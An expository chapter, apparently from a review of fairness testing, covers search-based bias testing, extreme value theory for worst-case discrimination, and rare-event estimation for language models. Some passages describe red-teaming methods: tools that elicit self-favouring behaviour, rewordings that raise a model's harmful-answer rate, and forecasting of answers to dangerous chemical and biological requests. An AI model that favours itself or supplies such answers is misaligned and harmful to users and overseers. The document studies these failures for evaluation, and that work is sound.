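ADF uses the gradient, which measures how much a neural network's output changes when each input changes slightly. If raising savings by one step would move the score by 0.45 and raising age by one step would move it by 0.1, ADF changes savings first. It starts from real records and looks for changes that widen the gap between the two outputs in a pair. Once it finds a failing pair, it makes the changes least likely to stop the pair from failing. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 40.9% of ADF's distinct cases failed, compared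 with 18.2% for Aequitas, and ADF found about 25 times as many failures.

Much of that 25-fold difference comes from how the experiment allotted attempts. Each method got another 1,000 attempts for every failure it found in the opening phase, and ADF found more of these failures, so it got many more attempts. When both methods started from the same failures and had the same number of attempts, ADF found about 2.5 times as many failures as the other method. ADF needs access to the network's internal calculations, which a company that buys a model may not have.

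### Newer searches

Recent work still builds on these old tools. For example, *Fairness Invariants* (2026) uses a version of Themis to find failing cases in neural networks.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) adds a layer called CausalFT to existing searches, including ADF. One of its data sets has 284,556 real records but about 4 quadrillion possible ones, so the search needs guidance. CausalFT estimates which other field the protected attribute influences most. For race in data on law students, this was the law school admission test score. During the search, the two records in a pair may differ in that field as well as in race. Afterwards, CausalFT looks for real records that match the generated ones in everything except race, so that the final pairs differ only in race. CausalFT improved on the original search in 93% of 1,296 comparisons.

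*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents a method that traces a network's calculation for one case, then solves for an input that would take a different path. For one network, the method found a failing case after 80 attempts to explore new paths. The paper warns that a search that finds nothing doesn't necessarily prove that the model is fair. The search may have run out of time or tried the wrong inputs.

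### Scenarios and conversations for language models

A tester can vary the user's situation, the task, the tone and the length of the conversation, because a language model's input has no fixed list of fields. Usually a second language model writes the cases and a third scores the answers. It is hard to produce varied cases from fixed sentence patterns. *GenFair* (2025), which generates bias tests for language models automatically, scored 76.7 on a measure of how much the tests differ in meaning, compared with 24.8 for an older grammar-based method.

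Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, automates the whole process. The tester describes a behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when choosing between several options. One model analyses what the behaviour would look like, another generates situations that might bring it out, and a third plays the user and any tools the tested model can call. A judge model then scores each conversation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bloom measures both how frequent a behaviour is and how severe. But the frequency depends on the situations Bloom generates. If 30 of 100 conversations show favouritism, a different description of the same behaviour might produce situations that bring it out in only 10.

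Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 2% chance of relying on a stereotype, and the replies are independent, a conversation with ten replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one that does. Longer conversations also make paired tests harder. Two conversations that initially differ only in a name may diverge after the first reply, and any later difference could come from the new context rather than the name. A tester can fix the user's messages in advance, but they may not make sense as responses to what the model said. A simulated user responds naturally but may treat the two names differently.

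Adversarial bias benchmarks take a request that invites a stereotype, vary its framing or disguise its purpose, and record whether the model refuses, corrects the stereotype or goes along with it. This measures how well the model resists a hostile user, not how it treats an ordinary applicant. A model could refuse every request for a racist joke and still let applicants' names affect how it ranks their CVs. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which popular tests could clear a system that discriminates.

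### Humanity's First Exam

A tester can also write many cases and keep only those that some model gets wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The method applies to bias as well, though the exam doesn't test for it.

They kept a question only if any of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants that changed names, the order of clauses or details of the picture, and again kept only those that some model failed. They checked that at least three of four people could answer the original question and removed ambiguous items, which left 136 families of four questions each. They also tested 18 other models, although they had used some of these models' answers when removing ambiguous items and choosing which variants to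 drop.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score requires a model to be right on all four questions in a family, four times each, or 16 times in a row. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated this score from the results. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the estimated chance that four attempts would all succeed is

$$\binom{c}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}$$

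With one wrong answer in six, this is 5/15, or 33%, although the single-try score for that question is 83%. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the family's score. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86%. Lower down, the gap widens quickly:

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
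| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Some drop in score is inevitable when a single mistake fails a whole family of four questions. The best five models averaged 86%, rather than the roughly 60% expected if their mistakes had been scattered at random, because mistakes tended to recur on the same question. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. But failing one question was a poor predictor of whether a model would fail its variants. For the 12 best models, most families with any mistake had mistakes on only one question.

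A loan test could use the same design, running four wordings of each application four times each. With only one wording, the model might happen to treat both names alike. The lender would also need to run every wording with the name unchanged to establish a noise floor for the 16-run score.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the exam's scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because they chose questions that caused mistakes. Choosing questions this way also lets in some that aren't especially hard. If each of five models had a 2% chance of failing a question, there would be a 33% chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts. The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. People answered 91% of the final set's original questions correctly, but they had only one try and weren't tested on the variants.

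### Rare scenes in driving simulators

Developers of self-driving cars search for dangerous scenes in simulators, because searching on real roads would be slow and could hurt someone. They describe a scene as a list of numbers, such as the pedestrian's height, walking speed and clothing colour, the time of day, the amount of rain and the position of a parked van. Eight such numbers with ten possible values each give 100 million scenes. At one minute per scene, a single computer would need about 190 years to run them all.

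A search uses a score, such as how much room a car has left when it stops, to choose which scenes to test next. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 21 metres to stop. If it detects a child at 30 metres, it stops with 9 metres to spare. If dusk reduces the detection distance to 22 metres, it stops with 1 metre to spare. The car stops in time in both scenes, but the smaller margin at dusk is a reason to try darker scenes. If rain cuts the detection distance to 18 metres, the car hits the child at about 22 km/h.

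A simulator also allows a clean paired test, because the tester can replace an adult with a child, or change a pedestrian's skin tone, and keep the rest of the scene the same. In 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues found evidence that such changes matter when they tested eight pedestrian detectors, developed by researchers, on photographs of real streets. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and people with darker skin about 7.5 points more often than people with lighter skin. The skin-tone result is based on far fewer labelled people (3,513, compared with 20,115 for age), and the revised paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, identifies age as the main problem.

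These figures don't translate directly into accidents. A car sees a pedestrian in many images and may also have radar or lidar, so missing someone in one photograph may not matter. Children are also harder to see at a distance because they are shorter, but that doesn't reduce the danger to them. A simulator can follow the whole encounter, but its result depends on how realistically it draws skin, clothing and shadows. Engineers therefore need to recreate some of the simulated failures with dummies on a test track before they trust the other results.

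### Cases that could not exist

A search that can change any attribute may find failures among people who could not exist, a problem Galhotra and colleagues warned about from the start. For example, education depends on age, so changing one without the other can produce a ten-year-old with a doctorate.

Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, checked by hand 100 cases of the kind that Themis generates. One was a Black man, listed as a husband, who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner. Changing his sex to female turned a favourable prediction into an unfavourable one. When the researchers also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction became favourable again. After such corrections, they judged that the simple swap had raised a false alarm for 20.4% of the cases with no real discrimination and missed 27.5% of the cases with it. These rates depend on what counts as a proper correction,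 and the 17 students in their survey often disagreed about that, with some thinking a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife.

The problem also affects tools that explain a decision by generating a similar person who would have received a different decision. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) checked the records from one such tool, DiCE, against rules about which values can occur together. On one data set, 55.9% of the records broke a rule, as did 97.1% on another and 100% on two more. The paper's own method produced no records that broke a rule, but it took between 2.9 and 10.5 times as long on three of the data sets.

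Other researchers train a generative model on real records and use it to generate test cases, as Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues do in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025). This produces fewer impossible combinations of attributes, but a model trained on records from a few hundred older applicants may leave out unusual people who do exist.

Strict rules can also hide discrimination. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) points out that if the rules forbid every record that differs only in the protected attribute, no pair can show that a decision was unfair. If a data set's rules allow only men to be husbands, a tester can't change a husband's sex without changing another field. A tester who then finds no failing pairs has learned nothing about how the model treats married women.

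An impossible record can still reveal a fault. If changing the sex of the 80-hour cleaner flips the prediction, the model's output depends on sex in some way. But the lender can't conclude from this that any real applicant would be affected, and should look for a plausible record that fails for the same reason.

### Many copies of one failure

Searching around known failures quickly turns up many more, but many of these may come from the same fault. When Zhang and colleagues applied ADF to online comments, they started from fewer than 300 that one classifier scored differently when the ethnic group was changed. By replacing other words with similar ones, ADF turned these into 261,746 failing texts. Choosing the replacements at random worked almost as well, with 83% of the altered texts failing on average across all their classifiers, compared with 92% for ADF. Most rewordings of a failing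 comment also fail, so the total mostly reflects how long the search ran.

A tester can limit this by capping the number of cases from each starting point, or by rewarding the search when it moves away from earlier failures. The tester can also group the failures by apparent cause, fix one cause and search again. If the other failures disappear, they probably had the same cause.

Similar test cases can expose different weaknesses. In one family of four spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. Keeping only one question from the family would probably have hidden this weakness. It is safer to run the variants first and group the failures afterwards.

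Copies also cause problems when developers train on the failures. Udeshi and colleagues added only some of the failures Aequitas found, because adding all of them would have made the training data reflect the search rather than the population. After this retraining, the share of possible records on which a classifier discriminated fell by 43% on average.

### Why a search's failure rate is not a rate in use

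In the earlier example, the credit model takes 4 points off women's scores. If men's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the decision changes for only 4% of records, those that would earn a man between 50 and 54 points. A search of the same model limited to scores between 45 and 55, within 5 points of the cut-off, would find that 40% of its cases fail.

The failure rate in a search can even rank models in the wrong order. These are the results for the classifiers that Udeshi and colleagues tested for gender:

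| Classifier | Failing share of all possible records | Failing share of records Aequitas generated |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.8% | 35.0% |
| Ensemble | 7.7% | 37.9% |
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.9% | 70.3% |
| Decision tree | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Neural network | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The model designed to be fair looks twice as bad as the random forest in the search results, but it discriminates on fewer than half as many possible records. Its failures are probably close together, so once a local search finds one, it easily finds others.

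The figures in the middle column treat every combination of values as equally likely, including combinations that almost no applicant has, so they aren't rates in use either. To find the rate among its own customers, a lender would have to run the paired test on a random sample of their applications. The starting data can also be a problem. Themis, Aequitas, ADF and CausalFT were all tried on the same US census records, published in 1996. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) criticises the field for relying on narrow benchmark data that exclude under-represented groups.

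Most searches also count failures without recording which group each one favours, so their totals, like flip rates, don't show which group is worse off. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) observes that these methods typically show that unfair cases exist but don't test whether the gap between groups is statistically significant.

A single realistic failure is enough to disprove a claim that the model never reacts to a protected attribute, and it gives developers something specific to fix. To decide how urgently to fix it, they need to know how probable it is. An ordinary search can't estimate this because it concentrates on failures, but Eshra and colleagues, among others, have developed searches that can.

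## Estimating the worst unequal treatment with extreme value theory

Suppose a lender changes the recorded sex of 10,000 past loan applicants and finds that the largest change in anyone's score is 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender expects a million similar applications. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them will show a larger change, because there are a hundred times as many. But the lender cannot tell how much larger from either the 0.35 or the average change. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics used to estimate such figures from the largest values already seen. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from only a few decades of measurements.

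### Fitting a tail

The method ignores most of the data. The tester picks a high threshold $u$ and keeps only the exceedances, which are the values above it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that for most well-known distributions, the exceedances of a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves:

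$$P(X>x \mid X>u)\approx\left(1+k\,\frac{x-u}{s}\right)^{-1/k}$$

The threshold $u$ is the location parameter, which marks where the tail starts. The scale $s$ measures how far the exceedances spread above it. The shape $k$ determines how the tail behaves far beyond the data:

- **Negative shape:** the tail ends at $u-s/k$, and no value can be larger.
- **Zero shape:** the tail is exponential. It has no end but thins out quickly. With a scale of 0.08, the number of cases halves with every further 0.055.
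- **Positive shape:** the tail is heavy. It has no end and thins out slowly, so values far larger than any in the data remain plausible.

Some analysts instead divide the data into blocks, such as years, and fit a curve to the largest value in each. This gives the same three cases, which statisticians call type III, type I and type II.

Rearranging the formula gives the return level, the value that one decision in $m$ exceeds on average:

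$$x=u+\frac{s}{k}\left[(mq)^k-1\right]$$

Here $q$ is the share of all cases above $u$. When the shape is zero, the formula becomes $u+s\ln(mq)$. A batch of $m$ decisions has about a 63% chance of containing at least one that exceeds the return level.

These estimates assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. The threshold is a compromise, because a low one brings in ordinary cases that don't follow the curve and a high one leaves too few cases to estimate the shape.

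### Extreme counterfactual discrimination

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the theory to forecast the riskiest query a language model will receive, but Monjezi and colleagues apply it to attribute swaps on tables of data. They take one group at a time:

1. Swap the protected attribute in every record from the group and run the model again.
2. Subtract each person's original score from the new one. A positive result means the person would have done better as a member of the other group.
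3. Test whether the largest changes have a tail that allows extrapolation.
4. If they don't, generate realistic extra records for the group and return to step 1. Stop after 20 minutes.
5. Fit the tail to the 50 largest changes and estimate the group's worst-case disadvantage.

They call the difference between the two groups' worst-case figures extreme counterfactual discrimination, and treat anything above 0.05 as discrimination.

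The test in step 3 builds on *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart, 2011). The test measures how far each exceedance lies above the threshold, then divides the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The ratio is 1 for an exponential tail, less than 1 for a tail that ends at a finite value and more than 1 for a heavy tail. The two tails of a data set can differ. In daily movements of the dollar against the yen from 1979 to 2003, del Castillo and colleagues found an exponential tail for the rises and a heavier one for the falls. Monjezi and colleagues calculate the ratio for the 10 largest changes, then the 11 largest and so on up to 50. They accept the tail if the ratio never exceeds 1 by more than a small correction.

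For step 4, they tried two generators designed for tables. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one producing records and the other trying to tell them from real ones. TVAE compresses each real record into a short code, learns to rebuild the record from it, and then builds new records from new codes. They measured how hard it was for a simple classifier to tell real records from generated ones, on a scale where 1 means it could not tell them apart. For US census data, CTGAN scored 0.74 and TVAE 0.78, while records with every field filled in at random scored 0.01. For one medical survey, CTGAN scored only 0.05.

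### Averages and conditional value at risk

Average causal discrimination is the simpler alternative. Galhotra and colleagues used the term "causal discrimination" for a flip rate across a model's possible inputs. Monjezi and colleagues' version instead averages the changes in score within each group, keeping their signs, and subtracts one average from the other.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average of a chosen share of the worst outcomes. At the 1% level, it averages the ten largest changes among 1,000 people. Suppose everyone in group A would gain 0.02 by belonging to the other group, while in group B ten people would gain 0.50 and the other 990 nothing:

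| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Group A looks worse off on average, but only group B contains people whose scores depend heavily on their group. Conditional value at risk shows this, but on its own it describes only the people tested. Fitting a distribution to the tail also gives an estimate for the next 100,000 people.

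The measure can be applied to groups as well as to individuals. *Fairness risk measures* (2019) uses it to keep a model's average losses similar across groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, use it to reduce the data needed to audit many small groups. The sample needed to test reliably for the largest gap of any group grows in proportion to the number of groups. If the auditor instead averages over the worst-treated share of groups, the sample needs to grow only with the square root of that number. With 100 times as many groups, the first test needs about 100 times as much data and the second about 10 times. The drawback of the second test is that averaging dilutes a problem confined to one group.

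### The census example

Monjezi and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person has a high income. They then swapped "Black" and "White" in the race column. These are the tails they fitted, with return levels calculated from the formula:

| | Black group | White group |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 3,076 | 25,658 |
| Threshold $u$ | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Scale $s$ | 0.08 | 0.03 |
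| Shape $k$ | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Share above the threshold $q$ | 1.63% | 0.19% |
| Return level, 1,000 decisions | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Return level, 100,000 decisions | 0.65 | 0.25 |

For 1,000 decisions about Black people, the calculation is

$$x=0.20+\frac{0.08}{-0.08}\left[\left(1000\times\frac{50}{3076}\right)^{-0.08}-1\right]\approx 0.40$$

About one Black person in 1,000 would therefore have a predicted chance of a high income at least 40 percentage points higher if the record said "White". The researchers report 42 points, and rounding in the published parameters could explain the difference. For White people whose records are changed to "Black", the corresponding gain is 14 points.

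A tester can check the estimates for 1,000 decisions by counting, because they fall within the range of the data. With 3,076 records, about three Black people should have changes above 0.40. The theory becomes useful for larger numbers of decisions, such as the 100,000 in the last row, where the data contains no changes large enough to count.

In this example, the published measure of extreme counterfactual discrimination is 0.13 and average causal discrimination is 0.07, while the gap between the two return levels at 1,000 decisions is 0.26. The published measure is smaller than that gap because it compares the average change above each group's threshold, about 0.28 for the Black group and 0.15 for the White group. It is therefore very close to a difference in conditional value at risk, except that it covers the worst 1.6% of one group and the worst 0.2% of the other.

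Comparing the top 50 in groups of different sizes can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose two groups have identical exponential tails with a scale of 0.05, but one has 1,000 records and the other 10,000. The top 50 are 5% of the smaller group but only 0.5% of the larger one, so their average is higher in the larger group by $0.05\times\ln 10\approx 0.115$, more than twice the researchers' cut-off for discrimination. Comparing return levels for the same number of decisions avoids this problem.

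### Results across models

The full study covered four types of model and ten tasks, such as predicting reoffending or credit default, which gave 40 comparisons between two groups and 80 fitted tails. The researchers judged 76 of the tails (95%) suitable for extrapolation. Extreme counterfactual discrimination exceeded 0.05 in 19 of the 40 comparisons, and average causal discrimination exceeded it in 10. For example, when the neural network trained on census data was tested for sex discrimination, the average measure was 0.05 and the extreme measure was 0.21.

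The researchers also report that their measure found a disadvantage in 18 comparisons where conditional value at risk did not. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they took conditional value at risk from *Fairness risk measures*, which applies it to the losses of whole groups, not to changes in one person's score. Some disagreement between the two measures is therefore expected.

An attribute can strongly affect predictions for both groups even when the difference between the groups is small. In a random forest that predicted credit default, swapping sex changed the score by an average of 0.65 in the most extreme cases among men and 0.63 among women. The difference of −0.02 counts as fair, but the model's predictions for some men and some women depended mostly on their sex. Testers should report both groups' figures as well as the difference.

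### What bias reduction does to the worst case

Methods for reducing bias usually target the average difference in treatment, and reducing that average can make the worst cases worse. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 women a score 0.02 lower than it would give a man with the same record. A correction raises the scores of 40 of these women by 0.50. The average difference is now zero, but those 40 women score 0.48 higher than men with the same records would. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found a related trade-off in tabular data, where gains for one group came with losses for another.

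Monjezi and colleagues tested four such methods on all 40 comparisons. Exponentiated gradient combines several models to satisfy a fairness rule. Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic records to balance the training data. MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness, and STEALTH replaces the original model with a substitute. They measured average bias by the average odds difference, which averages the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, the two rates that equalized odds compares.

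| Method | Average odds difference | Extreme counterfactual discrimination | Comparisons where the worst case improved significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.03 | 0.20 | 15 of 40 |
| STEALTH | 0.07 | 0.04 | 31 of 40 |
| MAAT | 0.07 | 0.08 | 12 of 40 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.08 | 0.12 | 9 of 40 |

Before any correction, extreme counterfactual discrimination averaged about 0.07, ignoring its direction. Across the four methods, average fairness stayed the same or improved in 63% of cases, but the worst case got worse in 35%. (Some listings of the paper's abstract give 5%, which doesn't match its results.) Exponentiated gradient did best on the average measure and worst on the extreme one. In a logistic regression that predicted people's use of medical care, it left an average odds difference of only 0.01 between men and women but raised the extreme measure from 0.12 to 0.79.

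Part of that increase may come from how the researchers measured scores. Exponentiated gradient chooses randomly among its models, so they ran it 100 times on each record and averaged the answers. If those answers were yes/no decisions, as they normally are with this method, a small change in the underlying probability could move a person near the cut-off from almost 0% approvals to almost 100%, while the original model's score would barely move. The large changes still matter to the people affected, but they aren't directly comparable with changes in the original model's scores.

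The researchers also tested two methods meant to protect the worst-off, using only neural networks and logistic regressions, which gave 20 comparisons. One method, proposed in *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020), trains a model to minimise the largest loss of any group. It improved the extreme measure in 10 of the 20 comparisons and worsened it in 6. This is not very surprising, because the method looks at each group's average loss. A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still give one particular woman a much lower score because of her sex.

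The other method, the researchers' own ECD-Fair, spends an hour trying different training settings and keeps those with the lowest extreme counterfactual discrimination, provided the model remains accurate enough. It improved the worst case in 18 of the 20 comparisons and worsened it in none, while accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points. STEALTH, which doesn't target extreme cases, improved the worst case in 16 of the same 20 comparisons and worsened it in two. ECD-Fair was optimized for the same measure used to evaluate it, so its narrow lead over STEALTH is weak evidence that a tail-aware method is necessary.

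### Fits that cannot be right

A score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, but the tail fitted to the Black group in the census example ends at $0.20+0.08/0.08=1.20$. The researchers are therefore wrong to mark this fit as valid for an unlimited number of decisions. The error doesn't matter at ordinary volumes, because the return level passes 1 only after about 34 billion decisions.

Uncertainty about the shape matters much sooner. With 50 exceedances, the estimated shape has a standard error of about 0.13, so a 95% interval around −0.08 runs from roughly −0.33 to 0.17. The tail test can't settle the matter either. A shape of −0.08 implies a ratio of 0.93, and del Castillo and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 0.14 around the exponential value of 1. Keeping the Black group's threshold and scale fixed, different shapes give these return levels:

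| Shape | 1,000 decisions | 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| −0.08 (fitted) | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 0.17 | 0.49 | 2.18 (impossible) |

The estimate for 1,000 decisions is fairly stable, but the estimate for a million could be almost anything above 0.43. A tester should therefore publish an interval, capped at 1, with every return level.

Four of the 80 groups had heavy tails, including young customers in a bank's marketing data and men in the credit default data. The researchers do not extrapolate for these groups. Each of the four belongs to a different comparison, so only 36 of the 40 comparisons have usable tails for both groups. Since score changes have a ceiling, the true tail can't be heavy all the way out. A positive shape estimate probably means the threshold was too low or the sample happened to contain a few unusually large changes.

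Some of the fits that passed are also doubtful. At least a dozen have shape parameters below −1, where the usual way of fitting the curve fails, and two are below −100. Several of these come from logistic regressions. If such a model has no interaction terms, the tester can calculate the largest possible change in score from its coefficients, without fitting a tail, because swapping the attribute always moves the log-odds by the same amount. A shift of 0.44 has its greatest effect when it moves a probability from 0.445 to 0.555, so no one's score can change by more than 0.11.

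The tail test may pass samples it should reject. As printed, the algorithm uses the largest changes themselves instead of their distances above the threshold, which makes the ratio much smaller. For a heavy tail with a threshold of 0.20, a scale of 0.08 and a shape of 0.3, the correct ratio is 1.58, which clearly fails the test, but the printed version gives 0.57, which passes easily. The software may have done the calculation correctly, but anyone reusing the method should check this step.

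### Dependence on the generator and the swap

The researchers had enough real records for most groups and needed synthetic ones only for men in a German credit data set and for both sexes in a data set of 297 heart patients. In one test, they added 1,000 synthetic records to about 100 real ones for the men in the heart data. If the synthetic men resembled the real ones, about 45 of the 50 cases that determined the tail were synthetic.

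These data sets also give a generator the least to learn from. The two generators scored between 0.35 and 0.54 on them, on the scale where 1 means indistinguishable from real records. Engelke and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. Adversarial generators, the family that includes CTGAN, turn random noise into records. Uniform noise produces bounded values and normally distributed noise produces light-tailed ones, even when the real data have heavy tails. Generators of all kinds are also trained on few extreme cases, and the training usually concentrates on typical ones. A generator that leaves out unusual applicants may leave out those whose scores depend most on their group. The search also stops as soon as a sample passes the tail test, which favours samples that happen to lack very large changes.

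The limits of attribute swapping matter especially at the extremes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 swapped records contain a contradiction, such as a woman listed as a husband, and these records produce the largest score changes. Those 100 records could fill all 50 places in the tail, although they would hardly affect an average. The census data include a field that can produce this contradiction, so the large gap for sex needs checking. The tester should read all 50 records, which are few enough to check by hand, before fitting a curve to them.

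## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test, and very large harms

If a lender runs 3,000 paired tests and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million decisions. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ independent tests without a failure. A model with failure rate $p$ passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np=\ln 20\approx 3$. To lower the limit to one in a million, the lender would need three million tests without a failure.

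Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes even more tests than setting an upper limit on it. To get a standard error of a tenth of the rate, a tester has to see about 100 failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 runs, that takes about a million runs. Importance sampling, subset simulation and tail forecasting can all reduce the number of runs needed. Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, but mostly to study harmful, false or runaway answers rather than unequal treatment.

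### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the altered one does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $k$ answers is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

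Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are failures, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each failure then counts as 1/2,000, and the original model's estimated failure rate is $(100/2000)/500$, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues tested this on five small models, using 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than this brute-force method to give similar estimates, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

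The check is weakest for the rarest failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The researchers left out requests for which brute force found no failures. At this rate, this omission makes the remaining brute-force figures about 60% too high on average.

Each of these probabilities applies to a single prompt, and rewording the prompt can change the probability enormously. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A typical rewording would change it less, but an estimate for one wording can still be badly wrong for a user who asks the same thing in different words.

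An estimate can also be too low without any sign of error. The tutorial *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives an example in which failures occur in two separate regions and the altered distribution covers only one, so the estimate is about half the true value. Similarly, if an altered chatbot often insulted one religion but rarely insulted another, the tester would probably miss most of the insults to the second. Repeating the procedure would give a similarly low estimate.

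### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. Let $F_1, F_2,\dots,F_m$ be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with $F_m$ the failure of interest. Then

$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

*SAFARI* (2022), which uses the method to test explanations of AI decisions, gives an example with five probabilities of 0.1. Their product is 1 in 100,000. In practice, the procedure works like this:

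1. Draw 1,000 random cases from the reference distribution and score the severity of each outcome.
2. Keep the worst 100. The mildest of these sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 cases to produce 900 more. Reject any change that takes a case below the threshold, and reject most changes that make a case much less typical of the reference distribution.
4. Repeat with the worst 100 of the new set until at least a tenth of the cases reach the target, then multiply the shares.

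Subset simulation builds on its worst cases, as the directed searches described earlier do, but unlike those searches it also tracks how common the cases are, so it can estimate the probability of a failure.

Eshra and colleagues built RareTrap (September 2026), a tool that applies subset simulation to prompts. They looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost completely, both of which waste computing power. The minimum of 200 evaluations given in the abstract was enough only when at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused the failure, a rate high enough for ordinary sampling to measure. Rarer failures took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. RareTrap estimated the probability of a very long answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 3.4 in 10,000. Testing as many random prompts as RareTrap used for that estimate would have produced about one such answer. RareTrap's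 results agreed with ordinary sampling in all four settings where the researchers compared the two, but the researchers do not claim that it is accurate for much rarer failures.

These probabilities apply to artificial prompts, each a random string of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a helper model. Nemotron Nano 9B gave very long answers to 54.5% of the prompts made with one helper and 0.93% of those made with another. Neither figure shows how often real users would get very long answers. The results are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts, where the rate of very long answers ranged from 0.03% to 100%.

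Estimates for even rarer events can be too low or too high. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested several methods on very small models and events with known probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that caused the event and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate. Their own method, a relative of subset simulation, was usually less biased, but the overestimating method did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. A tester who gets an estimate of zero should therefore check whether the search could find the failure at all.

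### Forecasting from the worst test cases

Tail forecasting uses the worst prompts in a small test to predict the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. The tester first estimates each prompt's own probability of causing a failure. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that for large $n$

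$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-d}$$

and estimate the constants $c$ and $d$ from the ten worst prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000 would then fail about 1.7% of the time, although few prompts in the test failed more than once in 10,000 attempts.

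The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Forecasts for the single worst request, averaged over several test sizes, were that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, which supports fitting only the tail.

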